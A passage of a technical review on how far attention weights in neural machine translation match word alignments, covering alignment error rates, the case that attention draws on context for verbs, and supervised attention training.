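| Zahnarzt | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| termin | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.10 |

Adding the weights of the two middle pieces gives *dentist's* 0.60 in the *Zahnarzt* row and 0.20 in the *termin* row. Averaging the two rows gives *Zahnarzttermin* weights of 0.10 on *a*, 0.40 on *dentist's*, 0.40 on *appointment* and 0.10 on *tomorrow*.

Suppose fast-align links *morgen* to *tomorrow*, *einen* to *a*, and *Zahnarzttermin* to both *dentist's* and *appointment*, and leaves *ja* unlinked. Then *einen* is a match, and so is *Zahnarzttermin*, because its two highest weights are on its two linked words. *Morgen* is not a match because its highest weight is on *a*. The match score is 2/3, or 67%, and the mass score is (0.30 + 0.70 + 0.80)/3, or 60%. *Ja* affects neither score because it is unlinked.

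### The results

| Language paired with English | Match score, into English | Match score, from English | Probability mass score, into English | Probability mass score, from English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czech | 78.0% | 76.1% | 63.3% | 59.7% |
| Russian | 72.5% | 73.4% | 65.0% | 64.1% |
| German | 14.9% | 77.2% | 16.0% | 63.2% |

In five translation directions, the highest attention weight falls on a word that fast-align links to the output word about three times out of four, and 60 to 65% of the total weight falls on linked words. The remaining 35 to 40% may come from the decoder also drawing on subjects, objects and other context. It could equally come from errors in fast-align's links, or from softmax spreading weight thinly because it never gives exactly zero. The scores cannot separate these causes.

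For German–English, the highest attention weight falls on the linked word only about one time in seven, compared with 77.2% of the time for English–German. The reasons Koehn and Knowles give for doubting that attention corresponds to alignment do not explain the low figure, because they apply to all six models. Each model has to disambiguate verbs and uses a bidirectional encoder.

Koehn and Knowles also show one heatmap for each direction between English and German. In the English–German heatmap, most strong weights coincide with fast-align's links, and both the weights and the links are a little fuzzy around *have been* and its German counterpart *sind*. In the German–English heatmap, all the points appear to be off by one position. Koehn and Knowles are "not aware of any intuitive explanation" for this and report that translation quality is high for both systems.

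The remark about quality is well supported. Sennrich and colleagues report that human judges ranked Edinburgh's German–English entry first of ten in the 2016 competition. That entry combined several models and scored 38.6 BLEU, but a single model reached 36.2. In their study of rare words, Koehn and Knowles ran a German–English model with Edinburgh's training settings, without searching over alternative translations, and it scored 34.5, the same as their phrase-based system. So a model can translate at a competitive level while its highest weight usually falls on a different word from the one an aligner would pick. This is a more direct objection to inferring good alignments from good translations than the weak correlations in earlier work.

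The heatmap is weak evidence that a shift caused the low match score, because it shows only one sentence and the score does not measure how far the weights fall from the correct word. In a sentence whose words all link one to one and in the same order, weights that were perfect except for a shift of one position would score 0%, the same as weights on random wrong words. A consistent shift across the test data would explain the 14.9% score, but Koehn and Knowles do not report a score with the weights moved back by one position, which would have tested this directly. The shift does not seem to be limited to their model. *Adding Interpretable Attention to Neural Translation Models Improves Word Alignment* (Zenkel, Wuebker and DeNero, 2019) mentions alignments shifted by one word as a problem that a 2018 model by Nguyen and Chiang avoids. This evidence does not settle whether the model misplaces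 its weights or researchers pair them with the wrong target word.

### Weaknesses of the test

The most obvious weakness of these tests is that fast-align, the reference, makes many errors itself. Zenkel and colleagues trained it on 1.9 million German–English sentence pairs and tested it against human links. Its alignment error rates were 28.4% in one direction, 32.0% in the other and 27.0% after merging the two, compared with 21.0%, 23.1% and 21.4% for GIZA++. A translation model whose weights reproduced human links exactly would therefore still disagree with fast-align on perhaps a quarter or more of the words. If the figures for Czech and Russian are similar, the five scores of 72.5 to 78.0% may be close to the best that any model could get on this test. They may also overstate attention's accuracy, since attention and fast-align can agree on a wrong link.

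Some of fast-align's errors follow from its design. Dyer, Chahuneau and Smith (2013), in *A Simple, Fast, and Effective Reparameterization of IBM Model 2*, make the prior probability of linking target position $i$ of $m$ to source position $j$ of $n$ proportional to

$$\exp\left(-\lambda \left|\frac{i}{m} - \frac{j}{n}\right|\right),$$

where $\lambda$ sets how strongly the program favours the diagonal. It starts at 4, and training then adjusts it. German often puts a verb at the end of a clause where English has it near the beginning. Take two ten-word sentences with the English verb in position 2 and the German verb in position 10. At the starting value, the correct link has a prior weight of exp(−3.2), or 0.04, compared with 1 for a link on the diagonal. The translation probability of the correct pair must be about 25 times as high to make up for this. When fast-align gets such a verb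 wrong and attention gets it right, the match score counts an error against attention.

Errors in fast-align's links cannot explain a score of 14.9%. An error rate of around 30% might lower a perfect model's score to about 70%, and the English–German score shows that the links for this language pair are usable. These errors matter more for interpreting the five high scores than the low one.

The match score favours attention because it ignores unlinked words. Under the one-link rule, a word such as *ja* always adds a wrong link and so raises AER. In the worked example, counting *ja* as an error would reduce the match score from 67% to 50%. Koehn and Knowles do not report how many words they dropped. Dyer and colleagues fix the prior probability of leaving a word unlinked at 0.08, but the actual share depends on the text. Match scores and AER are therefore not interchangeable, even roughly.

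Another problem is that each direction has only one model. Neural networks start training from random values, so two runs on the same data can produce models that behave differently. With a single run, nobody can tell whether the German–English result reflects the language pair, the direction, the training data or chance. Design choices also matter. Ghader and Monz compared two German–English models with human links on the RWTH data and found an AER of 0.60 for the model without input feeding and 0.37 for the one with it. GIZA++ had an AER of 0.31.

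Koehn and Knowles write that attention does not always play the role of a word alignment model and may "dramatically diverge" from it. They support the strong wording with the German–English score, a heatmap of one sentence, and a remark that they had seen equally large divergence under different data conditions, for which they give no figures. They did not compare the weights with human alignments, and they call German–English an outlier among the six language pairs. Their evidence does show that attention can diverge this much, since one model that translates well is enough to establish that, but in their own table it usually did not.

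### The gap in Chinese–English

Attention disagreed with word alignments less severely for Chinese–English than in the German–English model, but several groups found the disagreement, and they measured it against alignments made by people.

Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2015), in *Agreement-based Joint Training for Bidirectional Attention-based Neural Machine Translation*, followed Luong and colleagues in using forced decoding and keeping one source word per target word. Without their own training method, plain attention had an alignment error rate (AER) of 54.64 from Chinese to English and 52.49 from English to Chinese, on a scale from 0 to 100. They put conventional aligners at around 30 on the same data. Liu, Utiyama and colleagues (2016), in *Neural Machine Translation with Supervised Attention*, cited this gap as a reason for their work and measured an AER of 50.6 for attention and 30.6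 for GIZA++. Tu and colleagues found a similar AER of 54.67 for plain attention.

The agreement between the groups is reassuring, but the three tests were not independent, because all of them took sentences from one hand-aligned collection and used implementations of Bahdanau's model. The figure of 30 for aligners also comes from that collection. On a different Chinese–English corpus, Dyer and colleagues measured 44.1 for fast-align and 45.8 for Model 4, compared with 16.6 and 10.4 for French–English. Chinese–English is hard for aligners as well, and the size of attention's disadvantage probably depends on the test set.

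The rule of one link per target word accounts for part of the gap, but probably not all of it. Luong and colleagues applied the same rule to English–German and were only 2 to 7 points behind the Berkeley aligner, although their annotators and sentences were different. This is consistent with Koehn and Knowles, who found good agreement in some directions, including English–German.

Some of the errors are hard to explain as the model using helpful context. Liu and colleagues show a training sentence in which the model aligned *following* with the Chinese word for *Pinochet* instead of the word for *follow*, and the English full stop with a word meaning *in* instead of the Chinese full stop. Attending to a verb's object may help a model translate the verb, but it is difficult to see how attending to a preposition would help it produce a full stop. Cheng and colleagues describe target words that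 connect to too many source words, such as the Chinese word for *Bush*, which connected to *president*, *bush* and *condemns*.

Liu and colleagues suggested that the gap might mean neural translation had limited potential, but their own translation scores make this doubtful. Their plain attention model matched or beat the phrase-based system Moses on three test sets, scoring 35.3, 36.0 and 27.8 BLEU against 35.1, 33.4 and 25.9. It did so even though Moses had more training data and built its translation model from GIZA++ alignments, which were 20 AER points better than the attention model's.

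## The view that attention departs from alignment because context helps

When a translation model puts weight on a source word that an annotator would not link to the target word, it may be making an error or using helpful context. The German verb *leiten*, for example, is translated as *run* when its object is a hotel, *chair* when it is a meeting and *conduct* when it is electricity, so putting some weight on the object could help a model translate the verb.

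Koehn and Knowles gave much the same reason for expecting attention and alignment to differ, but they did not test it. Ghader and Monz tried to test it, and their paper is the main statement of this view. In one example translation, they noticed that attention was "smeared out" over several source words when the model generated *would* and *like*. They wanted to know whether such cases are errors or something the model should do.

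### Two models that differ in one connection

Ghader and Monz trained two recurrent models on 4.2 million German–English sentence pairs. Both had four layers, an encoder that read in one direction, and attention that scored source positions with a dot product, but only one had the input-feeding connection. The vocabularies contained the 30,000 most common words of each language. They left rarer words unsplit so they could sort their results by part of speech and grammatical role, which belong to whole words.

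They then compared both models' weights with the human links for the 508 RWTH sentence pairs.

| | Without input feeding | With input feeding | GIZA++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| AER | 0.60 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Attention loss | 0.46 | 0.25 | – |
| BLEU on the RWTH sentences | 23.85 | 27.18 | – |
| BLEU on 2016 news text | 22.25 | 25.83 | – |

Input feeding closes most of the gap to GIZA++. Ghader (2020) extends the paper in a doctoral thesis, *An Empirical Analysis of Phrase-based and Neural Machine Translation*, and adds that 74% of the alignments in the RWTH set are one-to-one. The rule of one link per target word can therefore explain only a small part of the 0.60. Ghader also looked for the one-position shift that Koehn and Knowles found for German–English but did not see it in his models.

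### Attention loss and attention entropy

Besides AER, Ghader and Monz used two measures that take in more than the highest weight in each row. One is attention loss, which for a target word with a single link is simply the negative logarithm of the weight on the linked source word. The other, attention entropy, measures how widely the weights are spread, whatever the links are:

$$E(y_i) = -\sum_{j=1}^{J} \alpha_{ij} \log \alpha_{ij}.$$

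The entropy of the attention weights is 0 when one source word has all the weight and highest when every source word has the same weight. For a five-word source sentence, the maximum is 1.61 with natural logarithms.

Suppose a model generates *runs* from *Ihre Schwester leitet das Hotel* ("Her sister runs the hotel"), and the annotators linked *runs* to *leitet* only. Here are three rows of weights that it might produce:

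| Ihre | Schwester | leitet | das | Hotel | Attention loss | Attention entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.78 |
| 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.69 | 1.29 |
| 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 3.00 | 0.78 |

When 0.80 of the weight is on *Schwester* instead of *leitet*, the entropy stays at 0.78 while the loss rises from 0.22 to 3.00. Entropy therefore doesn't measure whether the weight is in the right place. Ghader and Monz are interested in cases like the middle row, where half the weight is on the verb and most of the rest is on its subject and object.

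Attention loss doesn't distinguish weight on the verb's object from weight on an irrelevant article. In the middle row, it would still be 0.69 if *Ihre* and *das* had received the weight that went to *Schwester* and *Hotel*. The loss reflects only how much weight has left the linked word, so showing that the departures are useful requires other evidence.

### Differences between parts of speech

Ghader and Monz tagged the English words by part of speech and computed how much of their attention weight fell on the source words that annotators had linked to them. The overall share was 54%, below the 60 to 65% that Koehn and Knowles measured against fast-align in five of their six translation directions.

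| Part of speech of the English word | Weight on linked source words |
|---|---|
| Numeral | 73% |
| Noun | 68% |
| Adjective | 66% |
| Punctuation | 55% |
| Adverb | 50% |
| Conjunction | 50% |
| Verb | 49% |
| Adposition (*in*, *of*) | 47% |
| Determiner | 45% |
| Pronoun | 45% |
| Particle (*'s*, *off*, *up*) | 36% |

Numerals, nouns and adjectives usually have one clear counterpart, and attention mostly falls on it. Particles show the opposite pattern. The possessive *'s*, for example, often has no German word of its own and corresponds to an ending or article. Attention entropy is also among the lowest for nouns, and for them it correlates strongly with attention loss. When a model concentrates its attention while generating a noun, the weight is therefore usually on the right word, so entropy could serve as a rough check on noun alignments where no human annotations exist.

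To find out where the rest of the weight goes, Ghader and Monz parsed the German sentences and sorted the unlinked words by grammatical role. For English verbs, 51% of the weight falls on unlinked words. Adverbs, including negation, receive 16% of that weight, punctuation 14%, and auxiliary verbs, subjects and objects 9% each. For nouns, the largest shares of the weight on unlinked words go to punctuation (16%), the complements of prepositions (12%), attributive adjectives and numbers (10%) and determiners (10%).

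These percentages are shares of the 51%, so subjects and objects together receive only about 9% of a verb's total attention weight (18% of 51%). Adding adverbs and auxiliaries brings the share for words that a linguist might consider relevant to about 22%. Almost 30% goes to punctuation and to roles too small to be listed. Punctuation may still be useful, because in a recurrent encoder the state at a comma carries information about the words before it, but attention to punctuation is hard to count as evidence for the view.

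The larger problem is that Ghader and Monz give no baseline. Adverbs, subjects and objects are common in German sentences, so weight scattered at random would also land on them fairly often. Ghader raises a version of this problem in his thesis, where he looks only at cases in which the highest weight is on a word that the annotators did not link. These are almost half of all cases. When the model was generating a verb, that word was a noun 31% of the time, a pronoun 17% and an adverb 13%. He takes the nouns and pronouns to be mostly subjects and objects, but adds that nouns may rank high simply because they are the most frequent part of speech.

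In his figures, when the model was generating a noun and put its highest weight on an unlinked word, that word was another noun in only 18% of cases, and the rest were spread almost evenly over the other parts of speech. If frequency were the whole explanation, nouns should draw a similar share whether the model is generating verbs or nouns, apart from the effect of leaving out the correctly linked noun. The difference between 31% for verbs and 18% for nouns suggests that attention does favour nouns when the model is generating verbs, but it does not establish that the model uses those nouns to choose the verb. An encoder state also carries information about the words just read, so if a pronoun follows its verb, as in *Heute leitet sie das Hotel* ("Today she runs the hotel"), weight on the pronoun may partly serve to give the model information about the verb.

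Ghader concludes that attention departs from alignment for nouns because the model has not properly learned where to attend, and for verbs because it is attending to context. So even on his account, the view applies only to some kinds of words, and much of the disagreement with human alignments is error.

### The argument from verbs

The case that the departures are useful rests on a comparison of nouns and verbs, the two most frequent parts of speech in the data. It needs one more measure, word prediction loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the next word of the reference translation. Ghader and Monz's reasoning, for the model with input feeding, runs as follows:

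1. Attention departs from the human links much more for verbs than for nouns. The average attention loss for verbs is almost twice as high.
2. The model nevertheless predicts verbs better than nouns, with a lower average word prediction loss.
3. Among verbs, attention loss and word prediction loss correlate only weakly, so the model is not much worse at predicting the verbs whose weights are furthest from the links. Among nouns, the correlation is higher.
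4. The weight that leaves the linked word goes to words that can affect the verb, such as its subject, object and auxiliary.

They conclude that attention to words other than the linked one is "necessary for translating verbs". In their view, training attention to match alignments would help with nouns but would make the model lose useful information about verbs. They also argue that a model does not need concentrated attention to translate a verb, because attention is more spread out for verbs than for nouns and its entropy correlates weakly with word prediction loss.

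The lower prediction loss for verbs is probably the weakest of these points, because verbs may be easier to predict than nouns for reasons unrelated to attention. Ghader mentions that the tag for English verbs includes auxiliaries such as *is*, *has* and *will*. These are few and extremely frequent, and the preceding English words often make them easy to predict. Nouns include names, technical terms and thousands of other words that the model has rarely seen. With a 30,000-word vocabulary and no splitting, many German compounds would also reach the encoder as an unknown-word symbol, which makes their translations hard to predict regardless of where the attention weight falls.

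Pronouns and particles raise the same issue. Attention for both is spread out, either because the model fails to find the right source words or because it uses several relevant ones. Ghader and Monz prefer the second explanation because word prediction loss for pronouns and particles is relatively low. But English has only a few dozen of these words, and a model that failed to find the right source words might still predict them fairly well from the English context.

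The correlation among verbs is better evidence, since it compares verbs with other verbs. Ghader and Monz use Spearman's rank correlation, which orders the words by each loss and measures how similar the two orders are. It is 1 if the orders are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other and close to 0 if they are unrelated. If departing from the links helped the model, the verbs with the highest attention loss would tend to have the lowest prediction loss, making the correlation negative. A weak correlation suggests that the departures do little harm. That is a reasonable argument against treating alignment as the standard for verbs, but it does not show that attention to context is necessary.

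A correlation near zero could also hide a real benefit. Suppose a model spreads its attention most widely for the verbs that are hardest to translate, and that this helps. Those verbs would have a high attention loss, and their prediction loss would be lower than without the spread but still not low, so the benefit and the difficulty could cancel out. The measurements fit both departures that help and departures that make no difference. Separating the two would take an intervention, such as moving all the weight onto the linked word at the steps that generate verbs and seeing whether the model becomes less likely to choose the right verb. Ghader and Monz did not try this. They point instead to the mixed results of training attention to match alignments, which is closer to an intervention but also changes the rest of the model.

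Ghader and Monz's own two models also fit the view poorly. The model with input feeding agreed much better with the human links and translated better on all four test sets, by 2.1 to 3.6 BLEU. If departures from alignment were generally useful, one might have expected the other model, with an AER of 0.60, to benefit from them. Ghader and Monz acknowledge that one could conclude from these results that closer agreement means better translation. The comparison does not prove this, because input feeding gives the decoder a record of its earlier attention and could improve translation and alignment separately. It does suggest that many of the weaker model's additional departures did not help. Ghader and Monz chart the losses and correlations for each part of speech only for the better model, so it is unclear which words account for the additional departures.

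### What happens with ambiguous nouns

If attention shifts away from the aligned word to bring in context, the shift should be clearest for ambiguous words, because only context can settle their meaning. Tang, Sennrich and Nivre (2018) started from this expectation in *An Analysis of Attention Mechanisms*. They used ContraWSD, a set of German sentences, each with an ambiguous noun such as *Schlange*, which can mean a snake or a line of people. They trained a recurrent model with one attention layer and a Transformer with eight, and used both to translate the sentences into English.

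Tang and colleagues used fast-align to find the step at which the model translated each German word, and recorded the attention weight on that word at that step. They left out words that the models split into pieces, which reduced the test set to 6,330 sentences. If the model needs context more for ambiguous nouns, the weight on those nouns should be lower than the weight on other words. The averages were:

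| Model | Ambiguous nouns | All nouns | All words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.48 |
| Transformer | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.57 |

The weight on ambiguous nouns was the highest of the three in both models. For the recurrent model, the difference between ambiguous nouns and all nouns is only 0.01, which is too small to show that ambiguity attracts weight to the noun itself. The difference is larger for the Transformer, but its figures are calculated differently. Each Transformer layer computes attention eight times in parallel, in what are called heads. Tang and colleagues took the highest weight from any head and averaged these maxima over the layers, so the weights at one step can add up to more than 1 and are not ordinary shares of attention. The results do rule out, at least on average, that these models shift weight from an ambiguous noun to its context.

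The German word *Stelle* can mean a job or a spot. In one of the paper's examples, the words *garantiert* ("guaranteed") and *Leuten* ("people") point to the first meaning. The recurrent model translated *Stelle* correctly while giving only a little weight to *Leuten*.

Tang and colleagues also found that the models translated ambiguous nouns more accurately when the weight on the noun was higher. Like the result for verbs, this is a correlation and needs the same caution. At weights below 0.3, many of the errors are nouns that the model left untranslated, so a low weight may be a symptom of skipping the word and have little to do with looking at context. Some of the counted errors were also correct translations. When Tang and colleagues checked by hand the nouns that their automatic method could not classify, 41% were translated correctly. Still, the correlation doesn't suggest that spreading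 attention helps.

The recurrent model translated about 80% of the nouns correctly and the Transformer 86%, as counted after the manual check. Tang and colleagues suggested that the encoder states already contained the context. If so, the state at *Stelle* carries information about *garantiert* and *Leuten*, and a decoder that puts nearly all its weight on *Stelle* receives that context along with the word.

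Tang, Sennrich and Nivre tested this the following year in *Encoders Help You Disambiguate Word Senses in Neural Machine Translation* (2019). They trained a small classifier that received a representation of an ambiguous German noun and a candidate translation, and decided whether the translation had the right sense. One version received the noun's word embedding, which is the same in every sentence, so it could at best learn which sense was most frequent. Other versions received the encoder state at the noun, or the decoder state at the step that translates it. The table gives the percentage of correct decisions.

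| Input to the classifier | German–English, recurrent | German–English, Transformer | German–French, recurrent | German–French, Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word embedding | 63.1 | 63.2 | 68.7 | 68.9 |
| Encoder state | 94.2 | 97.2 | 91.7 | 95.6 |
| Decoder state | 97.5 | 98.3 | 95.1 | 96.9 |

Nearly all of the improvement comes from using the encoder state instead of the embedding, and the decoder adds a few points at most. An earlier study by Rebecca Marvin and Philipp Koehn concluded that encoders do not collect enough context for this, but it had only 426 examples, compared with about 40,000 for training the classifier here. A classifier can show that the encoder state contains the information, but not that the decoder uses it.

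The expected shift of attention towards context did appear in this study, but in the Transformer encoder's self-attention, where each source word assigns weights to the words of its own sentence. Ambiguous nouns gave less weight to themselves, and more to the words around them, than nouns in general did. So context may be needed, as the original hypothesis held, but supplied by self-attention rather than cross-attention. In a separate 2019 study, Tang, Sennrich and Nivre removed the encoder, which makes it possible to see what cross-attention does without this help.

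The Transformer's cross-attention varies by layer. In the 2018 experiments, the average weight on the source word being translated rose from the first layer to the fifth, then declined towards the eighth. In a second Transformer with six layers, it peaked at the fourth. Tang and colleagues interpret this as two stages, in which the earlier layers find the linked word and the later ones collect information from related words. When the model generated *job* for *Stelle*, the eighth layer attended to *garantiert* and *Leuten*, which the fifth layer did not clearly do. This behaviour fits Ghader and Monz's view, but it appears only in the last layers, and the detailed evidence comes from one sentence.

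These results don't refute the claim about verbs, because ContraWSD contains only nouns, and Ghader and Monz had already found that attention is close to alignment for nouns. Translating a verb may require more context than translating a noun, particularly in German, where an auxiliary and its main verb can be many words apart. However, the encoder results remove one reason for believing the claim, because the encoder state at a verb may also contain the information about its object that the decoder needs. A more direct test would compare verbs like *leiten*, whose translation depends on the object, with verbs that have one usual translation, and check whether attention moves to the object for the ambiguous ones.

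## The view that attention should be trained to match alignments

Even on Ghader's account, much of the disagreement between attention weights and human alignments is error, which training can reduce. In 2016, several groups ran a statistical aligner over their training text and trained translation models to put attention weight where the aligner had put its links. They hoped this would improve alignments and, through them, translations. Both improved in most tests, but it is much less clear that the better alignments caused the better translations.

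### The missing target word

Liu and colleagues attribute attention's high error rate to the limited information the model has when it computes the weights. At step $i$, it has the encoder states, the decoder state and, in their version of the model, the previous target word. It does not yet have the target word $y_i$, because it needs the weights to choose that word. An aligner has both complete sentences and can compare $y_i$ with every source word. Liu and colleagues therefore liken attention to a reordering model, the component of a phrase-based system that predicts which part of the source sentence to translate next.

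Suppose a model is translating *I have a dentist's appointment tomorrow* into German and has generated *Ich habe*. The next word could be *morgen* or, a little less naturally, *einen*, with *morgen* at the end. The model might put 0.50 of its attention weight on *a* and 0.30 on *tomorrow*. If forced decoding then supplies *morgen*, the one-link rule wrongly links it to *a*, although the weights were a reasonable guess. GIZA++ has *morgen* in its input, so it only needs a high probability that *morgen* translates *tomorrow*.

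Chen, Matusov and colleagues (2016) give the same diagnosis in *Guided Alignment Training for Topic-Aware Neural Machine Translation* and describe where the problem does most harm. They translated product titles from online shops, which are full of brand names and codes. Their system replaces numbers and product specifications with placeholders. When the previous target word is a placeholder or an unknown word, the model has little information for deciding where to attend next, and a bad choice affects the following steps. As a result, they saw disordered output and repeated words, especially in long sentences.

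If the diagnosis is right, training should not be able to close the gap to an aligner completely, because even a model that predicts the next link more accurately still has to predict it.

### How supervised attention works

Supervised attention, which Chen and colleagues call guided alignment, changes only the training of the model. Liu and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. Run GIZA++ on the training sentence pairs and keep its links.
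2. Turn the links of each target word into a row of weights, split evenly if it has several links, as Ghader and Monz did with human links.
3. Give each unaligned target word the row of the nearest aligned one, preferring the word to its right. Link the end-of-sentence markers of the two sentences to each other.
4. Train the model on the usual translation loss plus a penalty for the difference between its attention weights and these rows.

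Step 3 is needed because the model has to put its weight somewhere even for a word without a counterpart. In the dentist sentence, *ja* stands between *habe* and *morgen* and is given the same row as *morgen*. The model therefore learns to attend to *tomorrow* when it generates *ja*, a link no annotator would draw. *Supervised Attentions for Neural Machine Translation* (Mi, Wang and Ittycheriah, 2016) links such words to the end-of-sentence marker instead.

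If $\hat\alpha$ stands for the rows made from the aligner's links, the training minimises

$$\sum_{(x,y)} \Big[ -\log p(y \mid x) + \lambda\, \Delta(\alpha, \hat\alpha) \Big],$$

where $\Delta$ is the penalty and $\lambda$ sets how much it counts. Liu and colleagues used a $\lambda$ of 0.3 for a large data set and 1 for a small one. Once trained, the model translates exactly as before and needs no aligner. They compared three penalties, the squared error, a multiplication penalty and the cross-entropy:

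$$\Delta_{\text{SE}} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i,j} (\alpha_{ij} - \hat\alpha_{ij})^2, \qquad \Delta_{\text{MUL}} = -\log \sum_{i,j} \alpha_{ij}\,\hat\alpha_{ij}, \qquad \Delta_{\text{CE}} = -\sum_{i,j} \hat\alpha_{ij} \log \alpha_{ij}.$$

The cross-entropy penalty is the same formula as Ghader and Monz's attention loss, except that the links come from an aligner instead of annotators.

Suppose a model generates *morgen* with attention weights of 0.50 on *a*, 0.10 on *dentist's*, 0.10 on *appointment* and 0.30 on *tomorrow*, while GIZA++ links *morgen* only to *tomorrow*. The squared error is ½(0.50² + 0.10² + 0.10² + 0.70²) = 0.38, and the cross-entropy is −log 0.30 = 1.20. If the weight on *tomorrow* drops to 0.03 and the rest moves to *a*, the squared error rises to 0.78 and the cross-entropy to 3.51. The squared error for one target word cannot exceed 1, but the cross-entropy has no upper limit,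 so it penalizes the model much more heavily for links it has almost entirely missed.

The multiplication penalty adds up the products for the whole sentence before taking the logarithm, so well-aligned words can make up for a badly aligned one. Suppose *einen* contributes 0.70 to the sum and *Zahnarzttermin* 0.40. When the weight for *morgen* falls from 0.30 to 0.03, the sum falls from 1.40 to 1.13 and the penalty rises by 0.21, while cross-entropy rises by 2.30.

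The choice of loss function made little difference. On the development set, Liu and colleagues' model scored 39.4 BLEU with squared error, 39.6 with multiplication and 40.0 with cross-entropy, compared with 38.7 without supervision. In Chen and colleagues' tests, squared error did slightly better than cross-entropy at the same setting, but they chose cross-entropy mainly because the translation loss has the same form.

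Mi, Wang and Ittycheriah used the Euclidean distance between the two sets of weights. They also tried smoothing the aligner's rows with a bell curve, so that each link gives some weight to neighbouring source words. With the narrow curve they chose, a word linked to one source word in the middle of a sentence has a weight of about 0.79 on that word and 0.11 on each neighbour. Smoothed rows may suit attention better than all-or-nothing rows, because the encoder states next to the linked word also carry information about it.

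### What supervision achieved

Liu and colleagues trained on 1.8 million Chinese–English sentence pairs. Supervision lowered AER from 50.6 to 43.3, a little over a third of the way to GIZA++'s 30.6. BLEU rose from 35.3 to 37.8, from 36.0 to 37.6 and from 27.8 to 29.9 on three test sets, an average gain of about 2.1 points (Liu and colleagues report 2.2).

The supervised model also corrected the two errors in the training example, the misaligned *following* and full stop. It still computed its weights without access to the target word, so that lack of access cannot have been the only reason for the errors. On a sentence from the test data, it correctly aligned *but* and the full stop, which plain attention had misaligned.

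The gain was larger on a small data set of 30,000 sentence pairs of travel phrases, where BLEU rose from 35.9 to 40.7, though the phrase-based system Moses still scored higher, at 45.1. Training attention on the aligner's links may bring in the aligner's built-in assumptions, which help most when data is scarce.

Mi and colleagues used five million Chinese–English sentence pairs and started from a stronger model that already had coverage vectors, which Mi and other co-authors had developed. Their aligner was trained on 67,000 hand-aligned sentences. They scored translations with (TER − BLEU)/2, where lower is better. TER, the translation edit rate, is the number of edits needed to turn a translation into the human reference, divided by the reference's length. Combining TER with BLEU guards against systems that improve one score merely by producing longer or shorter sentences.

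With supervision and smoothing, the average over three test sets fell from 14.24 to 13.04, slightly better than the 13.36 of a syntax-based statistical system. F1 on 447 hand-aligned sentences rose from 45.76 to 51.94. The aligner that supplied the training links scored 75.96, so the model closed only about a fifth of the gap. Some of the remaining gap may come from the extraction rule, which kept only the highest weight for each target word, and only if it was above 0.2, so no target word could have two links.

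Chen and colleagues' results depended on the type of text. For English–French product titles, BLEU rose from 18.6 to 20.9 with the best of five settings and to 20.2 with the worst. German–English talks hardly improved, as BLEU rose from 23.4 to 23.8 but TER worsened from 60.1 to 60.8. Chen and colleagues suggest that a model can learn to align talks on its own more easily than product titles.

They had more success on the talks when they used the same alignments differently. They cut the training sentences at punctuation marks into shorter pieces whose words GIZA++ had linked only to each other, and added these pieces to the training data. BLEU reached 24.1 and TER fell to 58.6. Supervised attention did help a system that already had these pieces and information about each talk's topic, with BLEU rising from 24.2 to 24.6 and TER falling from 59.4 to 57.7. So the effect of supervised attention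 on the talks may be real, but it is small and depends on what else is in the system.

### Training two directions to agree

Cheng and colleagues brought attention closer to alignment without an outside aligner. They trained a Chinese–English model and an English–Chinese model together and added a term that rewards the two for agreeing on their weights:

$$\log P(y \mid x) + \log P(x \mid y) - \lambda\, \Delta(A, B).$$

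$A$ contains one model's weights and $B$ contains the other's, so each cell of the grid has one weight from each direction. This resembles the agreement reward that Cohn and colleagues had added.

The measure of agreement matters more here than in supervised attention, because training can change both sets of weights. A penalty on the squared difference treats a pair of weights of 0.9 and 0.9 the same as a pair of 0.2 and 0.2, so two models could satisfy it by both spreading their attention thinly. Multiplying the weights gives 0.81 for the confident pair and 0.04 for the vague one. On the validation set, training with the multiplication penalty reached 32.65 BLEU, compared with 31.65 for the squared difference and 30.74 for separate training. Liu and colleagues took their multiplication penalty from this work.

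Alignment error rate fell from 54.64 to 47.49 for Chinese–English and from 52.49 to 46.70 for English–Chinese. Across the five test sets, BLEU rose by an average of 1.2 points for Chinese–English and 0.7 for English–Chinese. The attention weights also became more concentrated, with the average attention entropy for *festival* dropping from 1.55 to 0.85.

The drop in AER is nearly the same as the 7.3 points that Liu and colleagues gained from GIZA++ links, on sentences from the same hand-aligned collection. This is less surprising given that the English–Chinese model chooses its weights without the next Chinese word, while the Chinese–English model has that word in its source sentence. Agreement may therefore give each model some of the information it lacks, though only during training.

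### Letting attention see the target word

Peter, Nix and Ney (2017), in *Generating Alignments using Target Foresight in Attention-Based Neural Machine Translation*, tested the diagnosis more directly. They gave the scoring network the target word itself, as a vector $\tilde y_i$:

$$e_{ij} = v^\top \tanh(W s_{i-1} + U h_j + V \tilde y_i).$$

This did not work on its own. The decoder predicts $y_i$ from the context vector, and the attention weights used to compute that vector now depended on $y_i$. The network therefore learned to encode the target word in the pattern of weights and in the source word vectors, so that the decoder could recover it. Weights used this way need not fall on the source word that $y_i$ translates. Adding random noise to the attention did not help.

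Two other measures did. Peter and colleagues first trained an ordinary model, froze its encoder and decoder, and continued training only the attention with the target word as an additional input. With the decoder fixed, the network could no longer learn to read a code. Alternatively, they left everything trainable and added the supervised penalty, which forces the weights onto the aligner's links. They trained on 1.2 million German–English sentence pairs from the European Parliament, merged the links from both translation directions, and compared them with human links:

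| System | AER |
|---|---|
| fast-align | 27.9 |
| GIZA++ | 21.0 |
| Berkeley aligner | 20.5 |
| Plain attention | 38.1 |
| Target word as input, encoder and decoder frozen | 33.9 |
| Supervised attention | 29.8 |
| Target word as input and supervised attention | 19.0 |

The results partly support the diagnosis. With supervision, adding the target word lowers AER by another 10.8 points, which gives attention a lower AER than the aligners. Without supervision, it lowers AER by only 4.2 points, half as much as supervision alone does. The frozen model's result may understate the word's benefit, since the encoder could not adapt to it. Still, giving a model the same information as an aligner does not by itself make it a good aligner, so some of attention's errors come from the translation objective.

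A model that needs the target word to compute its attention weights can align a finished translation but cannot produce one. Li, Liu and colleagues make this objection in *Target Foresight Based Attention for Neural Machine Translation* and propose giving attention only implicit information about the next target word. Peter and colleagues used their model as an aligner and trained a second, ordinary translation model on the alignments it produced.

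### Separate alignment models

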